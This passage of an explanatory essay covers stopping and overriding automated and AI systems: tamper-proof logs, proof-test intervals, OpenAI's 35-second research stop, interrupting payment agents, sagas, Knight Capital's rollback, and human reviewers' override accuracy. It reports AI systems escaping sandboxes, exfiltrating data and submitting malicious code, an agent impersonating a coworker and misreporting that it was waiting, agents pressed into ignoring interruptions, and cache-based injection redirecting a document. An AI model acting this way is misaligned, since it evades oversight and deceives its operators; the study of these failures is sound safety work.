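The AI Act's general wording suits a law that covers both exam marking and power grids, but a provider could keep extensive logs and still leave out every override. Six months is also a short time to keep logs when harms emerge slowly. If loan officers keep overruling a scoring system in a way that disadvantages one group, the harm may not be visible until there are two years of repayments to examine.

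Cars also carry crash recorders, which save the last few seconds of data before an impact. The American rule long set this period at five seconds, with two readings a second. In December 2024, the regulator adopted a period of 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. If the signal for a driver to take over comes ten seconds before a crash, a five-second record misses both the signal and the driver's first reaction to it.

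### Keeping the record out of the system's reach

A system that can edit the record of its own override may destroy the evidence by accident. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database, and an operator stops it and restores the computer to its state an hour earlier. If the log is on the same computer, restoring it also erases the record of what happened. Shah and Kathrotia therefore put approvals and the log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

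The agent could also write something false. A language model asked why it acted may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its behaviour. In Shah and Kathrotia's design, the conventional software around the model records each event as it happens. The record can still include the model's explanation, but as the model's output, not as a finding about the cause.

Attackers also have reason to erase the log. The agent Ash deleted its own memory files when a stranger posing as its owner told it to. If those files had held the only record of that conversation, the owner would have lost the evidence of the fraud.

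A hash chain is a common way to protect a log against tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of text, and almost any change to the text changes the fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. They could then update every later entry to match, so somebody else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint or a signature that the forger can't reproduce.

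The chain can reveal tampering with logged entries but not events that were never logged. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker might steer an agent into an unlogged route or flood the log with entries. Their design also assumes that nobody has compromised the surrounding software and that the operator does not rewrite the store. The last assumption is hard to rely on when the operator is a company under investigation. One answer is to give outsiders access. OpenAI will share flagged behaviour and intervention records with the evaluation group Apollo Research under an agreement between them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

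### How often to test a stop

An emergency stop may sit unused for years. If one of its wires corrodes, the machine still runs normally, and nobody notices until someone presses the button. Engineers in the process industries call a test for such hidden failures a proof test, and they use a simple formula to decide how often to run one.

Let λ be the rate of undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. If the stop works just after a test, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore rises in almost a straight line from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, and its average is about λT/2.

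At a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or roughly one failure in 114 years of operation, a stop tested yearly (every 8,760 hours) has an average probability of 0.0044, or about 1 in 230, of failing when someone needs it. With tests every five years, the probability is 0.022, or about 1 in 46. The table also covers some less simple arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure when needed |
|---|---|
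| Full test every year | 0.0044 |
| Full test every five years | 0.022 |
| Full test every five years, plus a monthly partial test that finds 60% of failures | 0.0090 |
| Yearly test that always misses 5% of the failures, over 20 years | 0.0085 |
| Two stops, either of which is enough, failing independently, both tested yearly | 0.00003 |
| The same two stops, if 5% of failures disable both | 0.0002 |

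The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, so it doesn't suit a part that wears out. It also assumes that emergencies are equally likely at any time between tests, that every test finds every failure, and that repairs take no time and leave the stop as good as new. In the fourth row, tests miss one failure in twenty, which nearly doubles the probability over the machine's life because the missed failures accumulate for two decades.

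The last two rows show the limits of adding a second stop. If the two stops fail independently, the average probability that both have failed is (λT)²/3, which is tiny. If one failure in twenty disables both, perhaps because they share a cable, that probability is about nine times higher. Separating the cables then does more good than adding a third button.

None of these figures covers errors in design or software. At Chernobyl, the control rods moved as intended, but their design was faulty. A software error may not appear for years and then occur every time a particular situation arises, so it isn't random in time. Operators could test the stop every day without producing that situation. A probability of 0.0044 is therefore the chance that a part has failed, and the chance that pressing the button leads to an accident may be much higher.

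### Partial tests, drills and their risks

A partial test checks part of the stop without halting the process. In a chemical plant, operators may close a shutdown valve by a tenth of its travel to make sure it hasn't seized. This is easy enough to do monthly, but it doesn't show whether the valve closes tightly. In the table above, monthly partial tests with a full test every five years are only half as effective as one full test a year. Nearly all the remaining probability of failure comes from faults that the partial test can't find.

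A full drill goes from the first warning to the safe state and, ideally, through the restart. Because it includes the people, it can reveal that the night shift has no login or that two departments each expect the other to give the order. It also lets an organization check the end state. Shutting down every locomotive at Nantes for two hours in a drill, with someone ready to restart one, would have shown that seven hand brakes were too few.

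Some failures appear only when the system is busy. Waymo's confirmation requests worked well until a blackout made many cars send them at once. A drill under load reproduces such conditions, with normal traffic, many simultaneous alarms and the usual number of staff. Drills can still miss the failure that later occurs. Before its outage in October 2021, Facebook had practised losing whole data centres but never losing the network that connected them all.

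Testing carries its own risks. The accident at Chernobyl began during a test. At Three Mile Island, two valves that should have let emergency water into the steam generators were closed for the first eight minutes, probably because staff had left them closed after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the lamps that would have shown the valves were closed. The delay made little difference to the damage, but it added to the confusion.

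A test can also take the stop out of service while the machine keeps running. If each test takes eight hours, the average probability that the stop is unavailable is about λT/2 + 8/T. With the failure rate used above, yearly tests give 0.0053 and monthly tests give 0.0113, so monthly testing is worse. Testing every 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, gives the lowest probability, 0.004. Operators can avoid much of the loss of protection during tests by providing a temporary replacement for the stop, or by testing when the machine is already down for maintenance.

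### What OpenAI's 35 seconds measures

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a weakness in the filtering of its network requests and reached a chatbot on the open internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

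On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central stop for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must send its identification number with every request for model output, and the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. To handle the volume of requests, the software stores recent permissions for a short time, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

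The design has two strengths. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers change constantly. And if Control Room itself fails, the models refuse all requests. This fail-safe arrangement suits research jobs, which can usually wait, but a model helping to run a hospital would need a different one.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the company's targets from August: an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, then a pause if staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, the halt would take up about 1% of the total time. In September, a faster halt would have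 helped only if someone, or the monitoring system, had given the order.

The figure also doesn't measure the hazard. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how, after a stop, the job's own code keeps running and can keep requesting output it won't get. That code might still be copying files or carrying out an instruction the model issued a minute earlier. The halt can't recall messages that have already reached an outside service. It covers only research systems, and OpenAI has not given a time for withdrawing models that customers use.

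OpenAI continually tests the barriers around its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents meant to be isolated from them. The company also scans for models that someone has started without connecting them to Control Room, according to Diario TI. These are good tests, and running them continually suits systems that change every week. They can reveal ways out and models that the stop would miss, but they don't measure how long people take to use the stop. When the testing models fail to escape, how reassuring that is also depends on how capable they are and how honestly they tried.

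CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent measurements of the halt under different conditions, and no count of how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. The most informative test would be an unannounced drill. Staff could plant a harmless imitation of a breach in a running job at a busy hour, measure the time from the breach to the job's last output, and then check what the job's code was still doing. These drills would need to be rare, because reviewers who expect them may hesitate over a real alert.

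## Stopping a software agent part-way through a task

OpenAI's central stop can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, but it can't recall a message that the model has already sent. Any agent with access to outside services has this problem, because by the time somebody stops it, some of its work may be on other organizations' computers, where the stop has no effect.

Suppose a company's agent receives an email, apparently from a supplier, giving new bank details. The agent updates the details in the company's accounts, pays the supplier's three invoices for $4,000, $6,000 and $10,000, and emails the supplier to confirm the payments. At some point an accountant notices that the original email came from an unfamiliar address and stops the agent. The accountant doesn't yet know whether the email was fraudulent.

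### What a stop leaves behind

| The agent stops after | What remains | Recovery if the new account is genuine | Recovery if it belongs to a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the bank details | A new account that the next payment to this supplier will use | Pay all three invoices | Put the old account back before anyone pays the supplier |
| Paying the first invoice | The new account, and $4,000 gone | Pay the other two | Put the old account back and try to recover $4,000 |
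| Paying the second | The new account, and $10,000 gone | Pay the third | The same, for $10,000 |
| Paying the third | The new account, and $20,000 gone | Send the confirmations | The same, for $20,000 |
| Emailing the confirmations | All of this, and a supplier who expects the money | Nothing | The same, and tell the supplier that the confirmations were wrong |

If the email was a fraud, the company still owes the supplier $20,000 in every row. If it was genuine, a stop that automatically reversed everything would do harm by taking the money back. The accountant needs a stop that keeps both options open until somebody has phoned the supplier.

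The table also applies only if the agent stops between steps. If it stops after sending a payment order but before the bank replies, the company's records show an unpaid invoice, and only the bank knows whether the money has gone.

Tasks, permissions and locks can remain active after the agent's own program has ended. The bank may have queued a payment for its five o'clock run. If the agent started a second agent to write the emails, that one may still be running. The first agent's login token may be valid for another hour, so any program with a copy can still make payments. If the first agent was in the middle of a database transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all), the database may keep the supplier's record locked until it detects the lost connection and discards the changes.

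On 28 July 2026, security monitoring at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but according to AISI, the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a real, public software project. The institute stopped all related evaluations, but this could not withdraw the proposed change, which was already public.

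### Five ways to respond

People often use "stop" for several different actions, which leave different things behind.

| Response | What it does | What it does in the example | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent and keeps its place in the task | The agent waits after the first payment | Everything done so far, plus queued jobs and other agents |
| Cancel | Ends the task and withdraws work that has not started | The bank drops the payments in its queue | Completed payments and the new bank details |
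| Revoke permissions | Takes away the agent's access to a service | The bank refuses new orders from the agent | Orders that the bank has already accepted |
| Roll back | Restores an earlier saved state | The company's accounts return to this morning's copy | Money and emails that have left the company |
| Compensate | Takes a new action to offset an old one | Staff ask for the money back and send a correction | Fees, delays and whatever they fail to recover |

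A pause is usually the best first response for an agent of this kind because it is quick to apply and easy to lift. Staff then need to revoke permission to make payments, both for the agent and for any agents it started. After that, they can cancel the queued payments and compare the company's records with the bank's before deciding whether to finish or reverse the job.

Rollback can make the company's records false. Restoring this morning's copy of the accounts erases the record of three payments that have already gone out. The invoices now appear unpaid, so the next payment run may pay them again. The restored copy also lacks everything colleagues have entered since the morning.

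The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models did things nobody intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, to be replaced by formal guidance. Organizations should be able to shut an agent down quickly in an emergency, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The NCSC also warns that ending the agent's own processes may not be enough. Gulf News reports that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and break the connection between the agent and the computers running its model.

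Cutting off the agent's access to its model stops it from planning new steps, but the program that carries out its requests may still be working through a list of payments. Cutting the network stops that program from reaching the bank. It may also stop the company's staff from checking or cancelling payments, so they need their own route to the bank.

Short-lived permissions make it easier to stop an agent safely. Earlier NCSC advice, which New Business reprinted, recommends using temporary credentials and withdrawing any extra access once the agent no longer needs it. If permission to make payments expires after ten minutes, a second agent that the operator forgot to stop can make payments for ten minutes at most.

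### Sagas

Database researchers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A database normally locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction finishes. This is fine for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but a job that runs for hours would keep anyone else who needs those records waiting. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga.

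Each short transaction, T₁ to Tₙ, takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each one that might need undoing also has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on, that offsets it. If everything goes well, the database carries out

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If the job fails after step j, the database works backwards instead:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the example, T₁ changes the bank details, T₂ to T₄ pay the invoices, and T₅ sends the emails. If the accountant stops the agent after the second payment and decides to reverse the job, C₃ requests the return of the $6,000, C₂ requests the return of the $4,000, and C₁ restores the old account number.

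The company should restore the supplier's bank details first. Working backwards is a sensible default because later steps often depend on earlier ones, but here it is dangerous because it leaves the fraudster's account in the supplier's record while staff try to recover the $6,000. A saga doesn't lock the records between steps, so other people can see and use its half-finished work. A colleague who pays a fourth invoice at noon will send that money to the fraudster too, and the saga has no step to recover it.

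C₁ can also do damage if it writes the old number back without checking the record. The supplier may have since phoned in a third account number, and C₁ would overwrite it if a colleague had already entered it. A safer C₁ first checks that the record still contains the number the agent put there, and refers the case to a person if it doesn't.

Compensation can also fail. If each request to recover a payment had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the company would recover all three only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In a real fraud the requests aren't independent, because all three fail if the fraudster has emptied the account.

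It is therefore better to delay the steps that are hardest to reverse. The agent could prepare the payments and emails but release them only after somebody has phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. If someone stops the agent before then, only drafts remain. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which holding an agent's outside actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. Because this slows the task, a company would reserve it for actions such as a first payment to a new account.

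### Intervening before a step takes effect

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes software that checks an agent's work at seven points, from forming a plan to sealing the record of what it did. One of the design's five planes decides whether an action may go ahead, and the other four carry out that decision through the company's controls on networks, identities, devices and data.

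The most important of the seven points is the moment when a request leaves the company's systems. Blocking the request before then does little harm, but once it has left, somebody has to compensate for its effects.

Instead of only allowing or refusing an action, the software can choose among six interventions:

- Pause: the agent waits while the software checks the payment again.
- Escalate: a manager decides whether to accept the new bank details.
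- Narrow: the agent continues, but can only read invoices and not pay them.
- Modify: the software rewrites the request, for instance by replacing a full account number with a reference to it.
- Defer: the payment waits until a stated condition holds, such as a completed check of the supplier's account.
- Rollback: the agent returns to an earlier saved point, and the software compensates for what it has done since.

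Narrowing what the agent may do is the most useful addition for a worried accountant. The agent can keep matching invoices to deliveries, so a false alarm does the company little harm.

Tallam proposes that companies sort actions in advance by whether they can offset them fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit permission for those they can't offset at all, such as sending an email. Sorting actions this way is useful even for a company that never installs the software, because it shows which steps a person should pay attention to.

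The evidence for the design is limited so far. Tallam built the decision-making core, which took less than ten microseconds per decision and never gave an agent more authority than the person or program that had delegated to it. Tallam has not tested the whole system with working agents, and argues only informally that the six interventions cover every need. Rollback, the most demanding of the six, depends on banks and other outside services offering a way to reverse their actions.

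### How a rollback made Knight Capital's losses worse

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a program that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

The program broke large orders into smaller ones. It ran on eight servers, all of which still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When in use, Power Peg counted the shares already traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

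In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme about to start at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When trading began, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker switched on Power Peg, which sent small orders continuously because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading.

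In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg on those servers, and the marked orders that were still arriving now switched it on there as well.

Removing a recent change is often the right response when a system starts to misbehave. It failed here because Knight restored the old program while incoming orders still carried the marker. The same code had been harmless the day before, when no orders were marked. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if that version can run safely under current conditions. If Knight had first stopped accepting marked orders, the old code would have stayed idle.

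In about 45 minutes, the program made four million trades, or almost 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders. After it was stopped, Knight still held about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The later trades that closed them were compensation, since nobody could restore the market to the way it had been at half past nine.

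Knight had also missed an earlier chance to catch the problem. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

The SEC was deciding whether Knight had broken a rule on risk controls, which limits what readers can learn from its order. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) argues that nobody should read the order as a post-mortem, a document that explains how an accident happened. The order shows that removing the code made things worse, but it explains little about why the people who removed it thought this was a good idea.

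### Discarded text that still influences the model

A rollback inside the agent can also be incomplete. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, in which an abandoned part of a task still changed later decisions.

The software running a language model often keeps the results of earlier calculations in a key/value cache, which is faster than processing the whole conversation again at every step. Suppose an agent reads a forged letter with a new account number, the accountant rejects that part of the work, and the agent's software deletes the letter from the conversation. If the software keeps the cache, the model still works from calculations that include the letter.

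In Zhang and Yang's tests, an agent had to deliver a sensitive document to an approved recipient. An abandoned part of the task had named a different recipient, controlled by an attacker. They gave the model exactly the same text in two versions of the test, one with the old cache and one with a cache rebuilt from the text that remained. Any difference in the result therefore had to come from the cache.

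The document went to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. A neutral mention of the wrong recipient was enough in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for a direct instruction. When the experimenters replaced only the attacker's words in the old cache, keeping its length the same, all 25 failures disappeared.

Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases, and three never failed. All seven were fairly small models that anyone can download, so the results don't show how often the strongest commercial models would fail. The problem arises only if the software deliberately keeps a session's cache after abandoning part of the task. Some systems are unaffected because they reuse a stored calculation only when the matching text is still in the request. Zhang and Yang could not tell how commercial providers handle caches that customers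 can't see.

Rebuilding the cache takes little compute, so software should do it whenever a person rejects part of an agent's work. Telling the model to distrust rejected material did not solve the problem in the tests.

Even fully restoring an agent's memory often isn't enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. It judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These numbers are rough because an AI model made the judgments. In most of the runs, the agents were also trying to answer research questions, which changes little in the outside world, so restoration would probably help less often with agents that make payments.

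Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Rolling back the agent's memory would have ended the waiting but left the false name on the account.

### How a careless resume pays an invoice twice

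Suppose the supplier confirms the new account, and the accountant lets the agent continue. The morning's events might look like this:

- 10:00:00: The agent saves its progress. It has changed the bank details and paid nothing.
- 10:00:01: It orders the bank to pay the first invoice.
- 10:00:02: The bank pays $4,000.
- 10:00:03: The accountant stops the agent before it records the payment.
- 10:30:00: The agent resumes from its saved progress and orders the payment again.

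The supplier now has $8,000 for a $4,000 invoice. The agent could record each payment before ordering it, but then stopping the agent between the two steps would leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid.

The usual solution is to make the operation idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting an account number to 12345 is idempotent, because doing it twice leaves the same number in the record. Paying $4,000 is not idempotent by itself, but a bank can make it so by accepting a unique key with each order, such as the invoice number. The bank stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the earlier result without paying again.

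The bank has to keep each key for longer than a task might stay stopped. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, a task that somebody stops on Friday and resumes on Monday can still pay twice.

AI agents make these keys less reliable. An ordinary program retries an order by sending exactly the same one, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model rewrites its request each time, so a key calculated from the wording may not match. If the agent writes "Invoice 1041, paper" the first time and "Inv. 1041 (paper supplies)" the second, the bank treats them as two different orders. The conventional software around the model should take the key from the invoice itself.

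Idempotence doesn't protect against commands that arrive in the wrong order. Suppose the new account turns out to be a fraudster's, and staff restore the old number. If a delayed copy of the agent's first command then arrives, it changes the number back to the fraudster's. The accounts software should therefore refuse commands from a cancelled task.

### A contract for interrupting and resuming

Developers usually build agents on frameworks, ready-made software that saves an agent's progress and lets it wait for a person's approval. The meaning of "resume" differs between frameworks. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) proposes a common contract with six properties.

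| Property | What it requires | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The agent continues from the last recorded point | It starts again with the bank details |
| Effect exactly-once | No completed action happens again | The company pays the first invoice twice |
| Fork determinism | If someone goes back and gives a different answer, the new answer counts | A manager changes "yes" to "no" and the payment still goes out |
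| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save data that breaks its own format | The agent resumes with an invoice that has no amount |
| Consume-once | One approval releases one action | Two clicks on "Approve" release two payments |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved record always leads to the same decision about what to repeat | One server skips a payment that another would repeat |

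Khan wrote a mathematical model of software that follows the contract and used a program to check that all six properties held in every state the model could reach. One version of the model had 7.4 million distinct states. A separate machine-checked proof, in 196 parts, extends the result to models of any size. Khan also proved that five of the properties are independent, meaning that software can violate any one of them while satisfying all the others.

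The proofs concern the model, so Khan also tested five real frameworks, using fixed sequences of commands without a language model. Each framework behaved differently. According to CrewAI's documentation, restoring a saved task resumes it "without re-running completed work", but in the tests CrewAI repeated completed actions. LangGraph repeated them after a crash but not after a planned interruption, so a developer who tests only planned interruptions would miss the problem.

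LangGraph also kept using a person's first answer after they returned to a saved point and gave a different one. It stored the new answer but never used it. This is a serious fault for human override, because the person has good reason to believe that the new answer took effect.

Approvals also failed when several copies of the software resumed the same waiting task at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every copy carried out the action. A manager could trigger this by approving a payment on a phone, seeing no response and approving it again on a laptop. Copies on two separate computers duplicated the action in all ten attempts. Khan's fix records in a shared database that one copy has used the approval, and blocks the others before they act. Shah and Kathrotia describe a related failure, in which an agent gets a new single-use permission each time it retries or resumes, and so acts several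 times on one approval. The remedy is to keep a count, outside the conversation, of how often each approval has led to an action.

Khan does not claim that the six properties are complete. An agent also can't determine from the contract whether the bank received an order when the reply got lost, so payments still need a key that the bank recognizes. The contract covers only what the software repeats, not whether the task still makes sense. If the agent resumes after a weekend, a colleague may already have paid the invoices by hand, so the agent should check their status before continuing.

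### Agents that carry on regardless

All of this assumes that the agent stops when told to. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated scenarios covering 16 kinds of risk. One of these risks, called interruption failure, belongs to a group in which an agent fails to respond properly when people monitor, interrupt or correct it. In each scenario, another model played a user who pressed the agent to continue, and the agent had up to four turns to respond with simulated tools.

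A model acting as judge found unsafe behaviour in 47.1% of all runs. Interruption failure was among the less common kinds, which is somewhat reassuring. When agents had misleading information, 77.9% of runs were unsafe. In one of these scenarios, a summary listed a building as having passed all its inspections, but the original records showed that it still needed a fire-safety check. The agent read those records, then approved the building anyway after the user urged it to hurry.

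That result also matters when an agent resumes a task, because it often restarts from a summary of its earlier work. If the summary leaves out why the accountant stopped the payments, the agent may treat the three invoices as simply overdue.

The tests are a weak guide to how often a working agent would ignore a stop, because the scenarios were short and the tools were simulated. Adding a safety warning to the agent's instructions reduced unsafe behaviour for most models, but a stop shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In the NCSC's advice, instructions are one safeguard among several. DIGIT reports that the NCSC tells organizations to set out what an agent may do, which "red lines" it must not cross, and when it should stop and ask for approval.

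### Who has to reverse the effects

The 2026 update of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities for AI safety, adds ten principles for managing AI agents. One of them, interruptibility, requires that people be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. The update recommends putting the stop mechanism outside the part of the system where the agent reasons.

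Under the principle, whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. That may be the organization using the agent, the company providing the platform, or both.

This addition is important because a stop button usually belongs to a technical team that may know nothing about suppliers or banks. But "both" is a risky answer in an emergency. At Nantes, the firefighters, the foreman and the traffic controller each had part of the job, and nobody started another locomotive. The principle is also too strong if taken literally, because no one can reverse an email that the supplier has read.

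In the example, the platform provider can end the agent's processes and withdraw its credentials, but it can't correct the company's accounts or ask the company's bank for a refund. The company should make a named person responsible for each effect, with one correcting the supplier's record, another recovering the payments and another telling the supplier. It should also name the person who decides when the agent may resume. Recovering the payments is most urgent because a fraudster can empty an account within minutes. The person responsible for this needs the bank's emergency number before the agent makes its first payment.

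## How well people judge when to override

Someone who can override a system can err by leaving it alone when it is wrong or by overriding it when it is right. For example, an accountant who stops an agent's payments over an unfamiliar email address may have caught a fraud or held up three genuine invoices. Pressure to reduce one kind of error often increases the other, so a study that counts only one kind can be misleading.

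### When a good reviewer makes things worse

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of the 50 errors but also reverses 95 of the 950 correct decisions. Ten of the original errors remain and the reviewer has added 95, so the total rises from 50 to 105.

The reviewer may still be worth having, but only if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken reversal (95 ÷ 40). If the system reads scans for cancer, a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless second scan, so the reviewer helps. If wrongly refusing a loan does about as much harm as wrongly granting one, the reviewer makes outcomes worse overall.

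More generally, let p be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct decisions that the reviewer reverses. Overriding helps if a missed error is more than r(1 − p)/(cp) times as harmful as a mistaken reversal. In the table, the reviewer stays the same (c = 0.8, r = 0.1) and only the system changes.

| System's errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review | A missed error must cost more than |
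|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 120 | 0.5 mistaken reversals |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 105 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 101 | 12.4 |

A reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can make those of a good one worse. People also become less watchful when errors are rare, so c may fall as the system improves. An organization that installs a better model should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again.

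Counting how often reviewers agree with a system is not enough to tell how well they judge when to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mentions an audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool that assesses domestic violence risk. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. In the example above, a perfect reviewer would agree with the system 95% of the time, but so would one who overrode 50 cases chosen at random.

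### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system even when available information shows it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person.

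Most research on automation bias concerns tasks such as flying and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle check the answer. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasting, where every method makes some mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

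People may follow a system's recommendations for reasons other than trust. In June 2017, a risk assessment tool for American immigration detention stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. The officers may have trusted the tool, or they may have taken the change as an instruction.

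### Pilots who land when the rules tell them to go around

Pilots abandon the landing and go around on only about 3% of unstable approaches, although their airlines' rules require it. About 4% of all approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). The low go-around rate shows how reluctant trained people are to stop something that usually ends well, but it isn't evidence of automation bias, because the pilots may be flying by hand.

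The full study, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots. The pilots did not find the criteria for a go-around realistic, and a smaller survey suggested that managers were doing little to enforce them. The pilots' view has some merit, because they reported that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. If pilots abandoned all 4,000 unstable approaches, about 400 of the go-arounds could have such an outcome, compared with 12 now.

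Breaking the rule is therefore not always a mistake, but pilots still continue approaches too often. An earlier study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway concluded that a go-around would have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that match the real risk, along with automatic alerts, which they think could be the most effective remedy. With an alert, pilots would not have to judge their own approach while flying it.

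### Bail judges

Judges, by contrast, overrule an algorithm too often. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommended releasing or detaining the defendant until trial. The judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of cases.

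Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with a low score, which let the researchers estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

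They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, was compared with the algorithm releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge therefore didn't count as less accurate just for being stricter than the algorithm.

With the same share of defendants released, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. Ten per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which of the algorithm's recommendations to override.

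The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases. Their better decisions seem to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

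These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Judges with more time and information might do better. But the algorithm was far simpler than current AI models, which judges might find even harder to improve on.

### Child-welfare screeners and a broken tool

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They did better when a fault made their risk tool show wrong scores. From August 2016 the tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20, and the highest-risk reports carried a "mandatory" label. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with that label.

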